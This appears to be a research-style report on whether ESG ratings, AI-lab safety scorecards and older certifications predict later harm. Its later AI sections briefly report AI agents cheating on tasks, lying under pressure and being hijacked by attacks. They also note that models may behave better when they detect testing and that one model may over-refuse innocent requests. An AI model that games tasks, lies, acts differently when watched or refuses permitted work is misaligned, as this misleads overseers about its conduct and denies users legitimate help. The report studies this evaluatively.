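The best-known evidence in favour of ratings uses news coverage. Serafeim and Yoon (2023), in *Stock price reactions to ESG news*, found that the consensus of several raters predicts whether later ESG news about a company will be good or bad. The raters were MSCI, Sustainalytics and Thomson Reuters, according to Mirova's research summary, *Stock Price Reactions to ESG News*. Across five groups of companies sorted by average rating, the news became steadily more positive from the lowest group to the highest. The consensus predicted news less well for companies on which the raters disagreed widely.

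*Which Corporate ESG News does the Market React to?*, a companion paper by Serafeim and Yoon, uses 111,020 days of news about 3,126 companies between 2010 and mid-2018. TruValue Labs, which supplied the data, uses algorithms to collect articles from the media, analysts, advocacy groups and regulators, and to judge how positive or negative they are. It leaves out companies' own press releases. A company's MSCI score on one day predicted the tone of its news on the next, and the link was stronger when more articles appeared.

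News coverage depends on both what a company does and how much attention it gets. A report of a chemical leak usually reflects real harm, and reporters may uncover abuses that no regulator has recorded. But an article praising a company's new recycling plan makes its coverage more positive without showing that it pollutes less, and a leak at an obscure supplier may go unreported. Large consumer brands attract more coverage than industrial firms that cause the same damage.

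Timing is another difficulty because MSCI marks companies down for reported scandals, which newspapers often cover for months. A low score may then appear to predict later bad news because both concern the same event. The evidence would be more convincing if scores predicted new and serious incidents a year ahead, after allowing for earlier coverage.

Serafeim and Yoon acknowledge that predicting news is only one aspect of a rating's quality, but argue that investors expect ratings to do this, because ratings reflect companies' commitments, which should eventually show up in the news. Their results do not contradict Cornaggia and Cornaggia's. Serafeim and Yoon used the combined view of several raters to compare companies, while Cornaggia and Cornaggia asked whether changes in one rater's scores for the same company meant anything. Averaging several ratings also cancels out some of their errors,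 so a consensus can be informative even if each rating is noisy.

### Past incidents and later ones

The economist Simon Glossner used companies' incident histories, rather than ratings, to predict later incidents. His *ESG Incidents and Shareholder Value* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) describes an analysis of more than 80,000 news reports of incidents at listed American companies between 2007 and 2017. Companies with more frequent and more severe past incidents went on to have more incidents and lower profits. Both the past and later incidents come from news reports, so some of this persistence may be due to journalists watching the same companies. However, the EPA records, which do not depend on journalists, show a similar pattern.

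Glossner also found that raters disagree more about companies with many past incidents. Since the consensus rating predicts news less well when raters disagree, it may be least predictive for the companies with the poorest records.

Records of past harm therefore seem to predict later problems better than records of policies do. The concerns KLD recorded about companies predicted later penalties, but the strengths it recorded did not. Past enforcement also predicted later enforcement, and past incidents predicted later incidents. Chatterji and colleagues explain why with a mathematical model of a rater that combines a company's history with a judgment of its management. If harm changes little from year to year, the history already captures most of the effects of good or bad management. A noisy judgment of management then adds little, so the rater should give it little weight.

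The evidence for this pattern is not entirely consistent. KLD's overall score, strengths minus concerns, predicted later harm in Chatterji and colleagues' sample but had little predictive value in Marshall and colleagues' larger and more recent one. RepRisk's index, which records incidents, did not predict enforcement or lawsuits. However, the working paper prints the index's estimated effect as exactly zero in every forecast, which looks like another error. A past record also reveals little about a new company, or an established one that has just launched a new kind of product. Many AI companies fit one of these descriptions, so an assessor has to rely more on tests and on evidence of how they are run.

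### Governance scores and data breaches

Kang (2015), in *Effectiveness of the KLD Social Ratings as a Measure of Workforce Diversity*, found that KLD's diversity and governance scores both predicted later performance. The abstract suggests that the ratings may pick up differences in management quality that past performance does not fully explain. This is encouraging for governance scores, but good performance on governance or diversity does not necessarily mean that fewer customers come to harm.

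None of these researchers tested a rating specifically against later data breaches or AI incidents. Such a test looks feasible for breaches, because every US state requires companies to notify people when certain personal data is stolen. A researcher could compare MSCI's data protection scores with later breaches per million customers. AI incidents would be harder to study because public databases of them rely heavily on press reports.

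### Volkswagen

In September 2015 the Dow Jones Sustainability Indices, which select companies for their sustainability scores, named Volkswagen the leader of the car industry. Later that month the EPA revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. The index managers removed Volkswagen in October.

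The case shows that a top-ranked company can do serious, deliberate harm, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens. Suppose that under a good rating system, 2% of top-rated companies have a major scandal within five years, compared with 10% of bottom-rated ones. Two of every 100 top-rated companies would still have a scandal, and people would remember those two because of the contrast with their ratings, but few would remember the other 98. To judge the rating, a researcher needs data on all 100 top-rated companies and on the bottom-rated ones.

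Before its Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, BP had a long history of safety and environmental incidents, including an explosion at its Texas City refinery and pipeline leaks in Alaska. This history fits the idea that past harm predicts future harm, but a single case can mislead, so testing the idea requires comparing many companies.

### What the raters say in reply

Raters can answer that they never promised to predict what these tests measure. MSCI says it rates financial risk to companies, and Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that raters do not claim to forecast any particular environmental outcome. The penalties in Chatterji and colleagues' sample averaged about $2,000 a year, which would hardly matter to an investor in a large company. A rating that left out such fines could still predict financial trouble well.

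Larcker and colleagues argue that if ratings capture financially important ESG risks, they should still correlate with later events such as regulatory violations, lawsuits and bankruptcies. They also cite Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2022), who found that companies in ESG funds had worse records of compliance with labour and environmental law than companies in other funds. Fund managers consider more than ratings when they choose shares, so the finding is not a clean test of any rater.

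According to Larcker and colleagues, MSCI's chief executive conceded to Bloomberg Businessweek that ordinary investors in ESG funds do not realise that his company's ratings measure risks to companies.

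## Scorecards of AI governance and of AI laboratories

MSCI's published examples of data-protection indicators do not cover AI, so investors who want to compare companies on AI often use governance KPIs. These are simple, countable facts about how a company is run, such as whether a board committee oversees AI. ISS-Corporate's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) reviewed the public disclosures of 3,048 US companies and found that 245 (8%) disclosed board-level oversight of AI.

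### Why the counts differ

Other researchers report much higher figures. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) puts board or committee oversight at 40%. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (Wenger, 2026) reports just over half for the S&P 100, an index of very large American companies. Wenger works for Glass Lewis, which advises shareholders on how to vote. ISS-Corporate's *Roughly 15 Percent of Large U.S. Companies Disclose Board Oversight of AI* (2024) is an older count that covered the S&P 500.

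| Source | Companies | What counted as oversight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISS-Corporate, 2024 | S&P 500 | Board or committee responsibility, a director with AI expertise, or an AI ethics board | about 15% |
| ISS-Corporate, 2026 | 3,048 US companies | Board-level oversight | 8% |
| Wenger, 2026 | S&P 100 | Board-level oversight | just over 50% |
| Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, 2026 | 2,972 companies in several regions | Board or committee oversight | 40% |

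Company size explains much of the spread. If Glass Lewis and ISS-Corporate had counted the same thing, at least 51 of the 245 companies would be in the S&P 100 and at most 194 would be among the other 2,948, which is under 7%. The two ISS-Corporate figures do not mean that oversight halved in two years, because the later sample has six times as many companies, most of them smaller, and the earlier definition was broader. *AI in Focus in 2025* (Rizak and Lomax, 2025) found that the share of companies disclosing some board oversight had risen by more than 84% in a year.

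The results also depend on the sources used. According to *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations* (Morrison, 2026), ISS-Corporate used proxy disclosures, which companies send to shareholders before a vote. A company that describes its AI committee only on its website would therefore count as having none. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO combined public disclosures with answers to a questionnaire, which gives companies a second chance to mention a committee. Companies with something to report are also probably more willing to answer.

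Fewer companies meet the more specific indicators. The foundation's survey found that 13% of companies follow a recognised AI governance framework and 2.7%, or about 80 companies, keep a model registry, an inventory of the AI systems they run. A registry is probably better evidence of safety than a board committee, because a company cannot fix or withdraw a system it has lost track of. The figures also change with small differences in wording. Altiorem's *Responsible AI in practice*, a summary of the same report, says 13% of companies align their AI strategy with a formal framework, while Digital Watch's *Responsible AI gaps highlighted in UNESCO and Thomson Reuters Foundation report* says 10% are publicly committed to following one.

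Readers can easily assume that companies that don't disclose AI assessments don't conduct them. Thomson Reuters writes that 72% of companies "conduct no AI impact assessments", but the data come largely from what companies publish. A bank that assesses every model and keeps the results private may therefore look the same as one that assesses nothing.

Some KPIs concern the directors. According to Altiorem's summary, 13% of S&P 500 companies have directors with AI expertise, and 14% of boards regularly discuss AI. An expert director may ask better questions, but neither figure shows whether a board has ever stopped a dangerous product.

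In 2024, after talking to 28 companies, Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, and the fund manager Alphinity released a framework for investors. Under the framework, an investor first considers the social and environmental effects of a company's particular uses of AI, and only then looks at governance indicators and questions the company about specific risks. This order makes sense because the lack of a board committee is far more worrying at an insurer that uses AI to reject claims than at a supermarket that uses it to forecast milk sales.

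### Safety frameworks marked against 65 criteria

A frontier developer needs a more detailed assessment, since its whole business is AI. Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies for limiting catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all twelve against 65 criteria that draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, used only the frameworks as evidence.

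The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. Within each group, the researchers weighted the criteria by their own judgment of importance. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 50% for moderate detail and up to 100% for exemplary coverage. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider").

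One criterion is whether the company has an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic's framework describes a similar position in detail and scores 75%. The frameworks of Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 mention a related role without detail and score 25%. The median score is 0%. Across all the governance criteria, Anthropic scores 49%. It scores 26%, 21% and 41% in the other three groups of criteria, and the average of the four is 34%.

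Anthropic received the highest score. OpenAI received 33%, G42 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%, while Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, so G42's third place deserves some caution. Anthropic's score is also out of date, because the company replaced its framework in February 2026.

Stelling and colleagues say they score the presence of commitments, not their quality. A company could promise to act once a model crosses a danger threshold, set the threshold so high that no model would cross it, and still score well. They calculate that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best provision any of the twelve companies had written for each criterion. That is three times the median, and a company could probably reach that score by copying text from the other frameworks, without changing a model.

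### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses a wider range of evidence. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected material on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Its sources were company documents, research papers, news reports, benchmark results and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. The institute sorted the material into 37 indicators in six domains, and seven outside experts graded the companies from A+ to F in the domains they knew best.

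The six domains count equally, but the institute sets no weights within them, so each reviewer decides what matters most. Because individual grades are confidential, outsiders cannot tell how much any one fact counted.

The whistleblowing indicators show how the institute turns evidence into a grade. It scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, grouped under five equally weighted headings. Meta averaged 6.9 for reporting channels, 5.7 for protecting whistleblowers, 1.6 for investigations, 2.0 for quality control and 7.5 for provisions specific to AI, for an overall score of 4.7. Meta received 10 for listing the kinds of retaliation it prohibits, but 0 on whether it exempts safety concerns from non-disparagement agreements.

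A separate indicator covers how companies treat employees who speak out. For Meta, the reviewers read about an emergency arbitration ruling that barred a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir about the company, with a $50,000 fine for each breach. They gave Meta a D+ for governance and accountability, and the index describes its reasonable policy scores as "undermined by active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement". Considering conduct as well as policies is an advantage over examining only documents. Anthropic's and Google's policies scored almost the same, at 5.7 and 5.6, but Anthropic received a B in this domain and Google DeepMind a C-, because reviewers also considered corporate structure and past disputes with staff.

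"Current Harms", the domain closest to safety, has nine indicators, including four sets of benchmark results and a record of serious incidents. The table compares overall scores (4.3 is an A+) with scores in this domain and on two of its benchmarks. HELM Safety combines five tests of harmful behaviour, and AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that it should refuse.

| Company | Overall score | Current Harms grade | HELM Safety (maximum 1) | AIR-Bench (maximum 1) |
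|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D- | – | – |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C- | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C- | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0.67 | 0.40 |

Alibaba's model came first on HELM Safety and Z.ai's came first on AIR-Bench, although both companies received a D- overall. Neither has published a safety framework, which lowers their grades elsewhere in the index. But the benchmark results do not prove that these models are safer than Anthropic's. Z.ai's model did worst of the eight on XSTest, the part of HELM Safety that tests the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, so it may refuse too many innocent requests as well as dangerous ones. It was also much easier to manipulate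 as an agent than OpenAI's model, scoring 75.8 against 41.5 on a test of attacks against agents, where lower is better.

Two of Google's averages do not match the detailed results printed beneath them. Its HELM Safety average of 0.87 leaves out a zero on a discrimination test, and would be 0.70 with the zero included. The zero may be a formatting problem, since that test requires an exact match. Google's AIR-Bench average is lower than all four category scores it is based on, which is impossible for an average.

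The incident record is the only indicator that covers harm in use across all the products a company sells. It includes research that found xAI's Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, of which around 23,000 depicted children. The reviewers gave xAI an F in this domain. But if a reviewer weighted the nine indicators equally, the incident record would make up less than 2% of the overall score. The index also doesn't adjust the number of incidents for use, so OpenAI's long list may partly reflect how many people use ChatGPT.

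Some of the index's indicators conflict. A company that releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, loses credit because anyone can then remove the model's safeguards. But it gains credit under user privacy because people can run the model privately, and under support for safety research because outside researchers can study it in depth.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

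*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, explicitly measures disclosure. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each, which cover subjects such as training data, risks and the effects of a model once people use it. Seven companies submitted reports about their own models, and the index team wrote reports for the other six. IBM came first with 95 points, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14 each.

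Neither xAI nor Midjourney disclosed any information about the data used to build its models, so neither received the points for it. A company that disclosed training on stolen medical records would receive them. That is reasonable for a measure of transparency, but a buyer would be wrong to treat IBM's 95 as a safety score.

The average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier, which Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) presents as a significant fall. The two averages are not fully comparable because the team added new indicators, made several old ones harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Leaving out two of those companies, xAI and Midjourney, raises the average only to about 45, so they account for less than half of the fall. The tougher indicators could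 account for much of the rest.

### Scores beside tested behaviour

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. The laboratory scorecards came out earlier, so the results allow a small test of whether the scores predict behaviour.

| Company | Safety framework | Model tested | Attacks on agents | Lying under pressure | Hazardous virology questions |
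|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.5 | 17.1 | 42.3 |
| OpenAI | 33% | GPT-5.5 | 41.5 | 9.9 | 84.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.0 | 53.8 | 99.5 |
| xAI | 16% | Grok 4.3 | 90.1 | 48.3 | 43.9 |

The framework scores put the four companies in the same order as the test of attacks on agents, except that Anthropic and OpenAI swap places, but a random ordering would do at least this well one time in six. The scores match the other two tests less closely, and a random ordering would do at least as well on each three times in eight.

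xAI's results are the larger problem for any company-wide score. Its framework received less than half of Anthropic's marks and its model was the easiest of the four to attack, yet the model did almost as well as Anthropic's on the virology questions and far better than OpenAI's. A customer worried about biological weapons would therefore rank these models differently from one worried about hijacked agents. The results also cover only one model per company. Google offers several others, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a customer choosing between them would need results for each.

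These figures also have limits. They measure performance in tests, where a lie harms nobody and a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. A small gap, such as the one between 44.5 and 41.5 for attacks on agents, may mean little, but the gap between 41.5 and 90.1 is much harder to dismiss.

### From governance to incidents

The laboratory scorecards would be more useful as safety measures if companies with high scores later had fewer incidents. Stelling and colleagues treat a link between better frameworks and lower risk as an assumption. The Future of Life Institute's method has four steps (choosing indicators, choosing companies, collecting evidence and grading), and none of them compares old grades with later incidents. Such a comparison would need care, because reviewers already mark companies down for past incidents. A low grade might therefore predict trouble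 only because it reflects past trouble, as KLD's concerns did.

The index covers only nine companies, too few for a statistical test of the grades, for the reasons set out earlier. Testing the KPIs for ordinary companies is more feasible. Suppose that each year 2% of companies without board oversight of AI have a serious AI incident, and that oversight halves the rate. A one-year study of the 245 companies that disclose oversight and the 2,803 that do not would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of detecting the difference. A five-year study would have about a three-in-four chance, assuming that companies stay in the same group and researchers can find all the incidents.

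Even a clear result from a simple comparison could make oversight look harmful, because large companies are more likely to disclose oversight, and they also use more AI and attract more reporters. Some boards will also have set up a committee because something had already gone wrong.

Surveys in which executives credit AI governance with higher revenue, greater trust or fewer problems do not answer the question. The same person usually reports both the governance and the benefit, and has an obvious reason to think the money spent on governance was well spent. "Fewer problems" is also ambiguous, because a company that keeps no log of AI failures can honestly report it knows of none.

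### The case for scoring disclosure

The best argument for these scorecards is that outsiders can check a promise only if it is public. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers normally report them. Stelling and colleagues could point out the breach because the commitment was in writing. Because older pledges were available for comparison, reviewers for the AI Safety Index could also see that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their commitments to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focused on those retreats.

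Public commitments can also become legally binding. Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of it. A vague framework is hard to violate, so the law gives companies a reason to write "may consider" where they might have written "will". A scorecard that deducts points for such wording counters that incentive.

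It is less certain that the pressure changes conduct. The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", and Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the July 2026 index, and reviewers credited it with a more detailed framework and more testing. The additional testing is a change in conduct, if Meta's account is accurate. However, xAI declined to answer the institute's questionnaire for the first time, and four companies weakened their pause pledges while the institute was grading them. When Sustainalytics gave more weight to policies, companies' scores rose with no sign of fewer harmful incidents. AI developers could likewise respond to scorecards by raising their scores without reducing such incidents.

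Scorecard designers could reduce this risk by giving more credit for disclosures that are hard to fake and that help outsiders measure harm. Incident counts published alongside the number of users or conversations would be especially valuable. Companies that published these counts would at first look worse than companies that didn't, so designers would have to give credit for publishing the figures, whatever they were, and score safety separately.

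## Older safety and quality certificates and the harm that followed

Certificates for workplace safety, quality and environmental management have the long records that AI scorecards lack. Thousands of companies have held them since the 1990s, and government agencies and insurers have data on injuries and pollution at certified and uncertified sites. Most are management-system certificates, whose standards set no numerical limits on injuries or pollution.

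### Injuries at certified workplaces

OHSAS 18001 was the leading international standard for managing health and safety at work until ISO 45001, which is based on it, replaced it. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined records from some of the world's largest certification bodies with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for 1995 to 2016. American workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones (a selection effect). Certification then reduced total injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

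To separate the two effects, the researchers matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had seemed about equally likely to seek a certificate, then compared how injuries changed in each group. For example, if injuries fell from ten a year to seven at certified workplaces and from ten to nine at their matches, the researchers would attribute two of the three avoided injuries to certification.

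Matching can only adjust for differences that appear in the data. If a new plant manager applies for the certificate and also replaces the worst machines, the estimated effect of the certificate will include the effect of the new machines. The injury counts are also imperfect, because employers fill in the bureau's survey from their own logs. Certified workplaces may log more of their injuries, which would hide some of the benefit, or they may log fewer to protect the certificate. But the survey goes to a statistical agency, not the certifier, so employers gain little by underreporting injuries on it.

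The selection effect appears substantial, and it is all a buyer needs. Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace* reports that each additional injury case was associated with a 21% lower chance of adopting the standard. Bureau Veritas sells certification, so it has an interest in publicising the result.

Among 5,147 Spanish firms, however, OHSAS 18001 certification was only loosely related to accident rates, and it was more common in industries with worse records. This and the American finding could both hold if firms in dangerous industries seek certificates more often, but the safer firms within each industry are the ones that apply. A buyer who compared all certified firms with all uncertified ones might then wrongly conclude that certificates indicate poor safety, because more of the certified firms would be in dangerous industries such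 as construction.

Evidence on ISO 45001 is thinner. *Enhancing OSH Performance* used ESG data from 100 organisations and found lower injury rates and fewer deaths at the certified ones. This is a simple comparison, so selection could explain the whole difference if safer organisations were more likely to get certified.

ISO 9001, a quality management standard, did much less to reduce injuries. It covers how a company makes sure that its products and services meet customers' requirements. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching the half that had adopted the standard with similar companies that had not. They measured injuries through workers' compensation claims and found that injury rates "declined slightly" at the adopters but total injury costs did not. The adopters' sales and payrolls grew faster, and far fewer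 of them closed.

Even the slight decline in injuries may partly reflect timing. Levine and Toffel's online appendix compares 471 adopters with 471 matched companies. Among those with enough history, adopters' injury costs had risen by about 25% in the years before adoption, while the matched companies' costs had fallen by about 4%. The adopters would therefore probably have improved somewhat anyway. But the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, because most of the Californian firms in the data were small and nearly two-thirds of the yearly records showed no injuries in the previous two years.

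### Pollution under ISO 14001

ISO 14001 is the environmental counterpart of these standards. A company that adopts it sets its own environmental targets and a system for meeting them. In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) describe its monitoring and sanctions as weak. They still found that, among over 3,000 US facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution, certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. In a companion analysis of nearly 3,700 facilities, Potoski and Prakash (2005) found that certified sites complied with clean-air law better than they would have without certification.

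Both analyses accounted for each facility's earlier compliance record, and the first also accounted for its earlier emissions. This addresses the problem that undermines many tests of ESG ratings, where a score may only repeat a company's history. Both analyses also corrected statistically for the possibility that facilities joined because they already expected to improve, but these corrections depend on assumptions about why facilities join, which nobody can fully check.

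*Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements* (2020) cites several studies that found promise in environmental management systems and several that doubted their value. It also reports that the vast majority of facilities with all or part of such a system never seek outside certification. This complicates comparisons between certified and uncertified plants, because both may run much the same system. If a study finds no difference between them, the system may have no effect, or it may work just as well without a certificate.

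American plants certified to ISO 14001 also put the standard into practice in very different ways, so an average effect may combine real improvement at some plants with paperwork at others that hold the same certificate.

### The chemical industry regulates itself

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American public opinion of the chemical industry, already poor, got worse over the decade. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices, and required all its members to adopt it.

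King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, explain that the codes demanded little. Members had to reduce waste and releases continuously, but each chose its own target. A company could meet the requirement by redesigning a production process or by using less office paper. Members assessed themselves every year and sent in a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

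King and Lenox used the EPA's toxic-release data for 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with those of others of its size in the same line of business. Companies that were dirty by this measure were more likely to be members, as were large companies, well-known ones and those in the dirtiest parts of the industry.

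After joining, members did not improve faster than non-members. In the simpler of two analyses, they improved more slowly, by 0.045 points a year on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.8. The gap was not statistically significant in the other analysis, which controlled for all fixed differences between companies. That analysis relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could have missed a real effect in either direction.

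The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so the association could have presented its members' progress as a success. But once Responsible Care began, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed outside pressure towards companies that had not joined. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

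Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to remove selection more thoroughly. They looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant whose pollution they were measuring. For example, if local politicians press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join Responsible Care. If it joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member's plant, even though nobody pressed Dow to clean up that one. If the programme works, plants brought in this way should become cleaner.

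In a 2013 study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership in the programme raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside it. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so the increase cancelled about four years of progress. An earlier version of the study, with fewer plants, found no change on average, and increases of 7% to 9% in some calculations of air pollution relative to plant size. Both versions contradict the claim that the programme reduced pollution, but the size of the harm depends on the data and the method.

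The method also assumes that events in New Jersey affect Louisiana only through membership. If Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up its operations in Louisiana, the programme would look better than it was. If Dow moved its dirtiest production from New Jersey to Louisiana, the programme would look harmful even if it had no effect.

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three problems with such programmes. Adverse selection means that the worst companies are the keenest to join, because they gain the most from a good name. Moral hazard means that members make less effort once they have that name. Free riding means that companies benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it. King and Lenox's data show dirtier members, which fits adverse selection, and slower improvement, which fits moral hazard.

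Membership may have done more to prevent accidents than to reduce pollution. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 range from 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year, depending on the correction for selection. This wide range makes the size of the effect uncertain, but a difference would make sense, because an explosion damages the company's own plant while a toxic release mostly harms the neighbours.

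### Adding outside auditors

From 2005 the association required members to obtain third-party certification. This is a useful natural experiment, because the same programme ran first without outside auditors and then with them. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. An earlier version (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reported that members' plants had higher emissions than other plants throughout, and that certification did not change how fast their emissions fell compared with those of other plants.

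*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and also found that certification had no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Because accidents are rare, this is weaker evidence than the emissions result, and the study might have missed a moderate benefit.

The most likely explanation is that the auditors checked the wrong thing. They certified management systems, but members still chose their own pollution targets. An auditor could confirm that a company had a target, a responsible manager and meeting records without asking whether the target was demanding. AI developers' safety frameworks have a similar weakness, since developers choose their own danger thresholds.

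King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up after the Three Mile Island accident. The institute twice gave the federal nuclear regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered the plant to shut down. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Rees's study is a single case study with no comparison group of nuclear companies outside the institute.

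### How a lax seal attracts the wrong companies

Websites paid TRUSTe for the right to display its privacy seal, one of the certifications that MSCI's 2024 method rewards. At first, the seal required little more than a published privacy policy, and later versions still relied heavily on what websites reported about themselves.

A small example shows how a seal like this can become a warning sign. Suppose there are 1,000 online shops, of which 950 are honest and 50 cheat their customers. The honest shops mostly have loyal customers already, so only 10% of them, or 95, think a seal is worth the fee. The cheats need one more, because wary customers avoid them, and 40% of them, or 20, apply. The results depend on how many cheats the certifier catches:

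| | Lax certifier, everyone passes | Strict certifier, rejects 90% of cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Honest shops with a seal | 95 | 95 |
| Cheats with a seal | 20 | 2 |
| Cheats among shops with a seal | 17.4% | 2.1% |
| Cheats among shops without one | 3.4% | 5.3% |

Under the lax certifier, a customer is about five times as likely to meet a cheat at a shop with a seal as at one without. Nobody has to bribe the certifier or forge anything for this to happen. As Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, shows, a seal should raise a customer's confidence only if

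$$P(\text{seal} \mid \text{honest}) > P(\text{seal} \mid \text{cheat})$$

In the example, 10% of honest shops get a seal, so the seal is a sign of honesty only if fewer than 10% of cheats get one. Since 40% of cheats apply, the certifier has to reject more than three-quarters of those applicants. A strict certifier would probably have an easier job after the first year, because cheats who expect to fail would stop paying the fee.

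Edelman compared website seals with ratings from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited websites, signed up with new email addresses to see how much junk mail followed, and checked downloads for spyware. Of 924 popular sites with a TRUSTe seal, SiteAdvisor rated 50 (5.4%) untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of about 528,000 sites without one. One of the 50 belonged to Direct Revenue, whose advertising software was disguised as a printer driver to avoid removal.

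Sites with sign-up forms and downloads can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways, and they may also have more reason to buy a seal. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison among only these sites. The gap shrank but remained statistically significant. The seal also seems to have become less selective as it grew. None of the 61 sites on TRUSTe's list in July 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4% of the 1,554 on it in January 2006 were. These figures depend on the assumption that sites behaved in earlier years as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

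TRUSTe did little to enforce its rules. It had revoked two seals in ten years, and it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything. Certified sites paid TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year, so it lost a paying customer whenever it revoked a seal.

TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. This is a fair objection, because a site can send too much email without breaking its privacy policy. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. TRUSTe added that one of the four sites he had named had appeared on its membership list by mistake and had never held a seal. If the list contained many such mistakes, some of the 50 sites don't belong in the count. But at the rate for uncertified sites, about 23 of the 924 sites would have been untrustworthy, so more than half of the 50 would have to be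 listing mistakes to remove the gap. In 2014 TRUSTe settled Federal Trade Commission charges that it had deceived consumers about its seal programme.

A competing seal, BBBOnLine, checked applicants more closely and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only three of its 287 sites (1.0%) were untrustworthy. This fits the theory, but the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant. Edelman writes that the advantage remains among more complex sites, but the estimate printed in the paper for those sites is negative. BBBOnLine was also slow to issue seals, attracted few members, and eventually closed to new applicants. A careful certifier can lose business to a lax one if customers can't tell their seals apart.

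### Which lessons carry over to AI

The programmes differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can suggest why some worked but cannot prove it.

| Programme | Harm measured | Standard aimed at that harm? | Outside audit? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OHSAS 18001 | Workplace injuries | Yes | Yes | 20% fewer cases |
| ISO 9001 | Workplace injuries | No | Yes | Slightly lower rate, costs no lower |
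| ISO 14001 | Air pollution | Yes | Yes | Larger reductions, but other research is mixed |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Toxic pollution | Yes | No | No improvement, possibly an increase |
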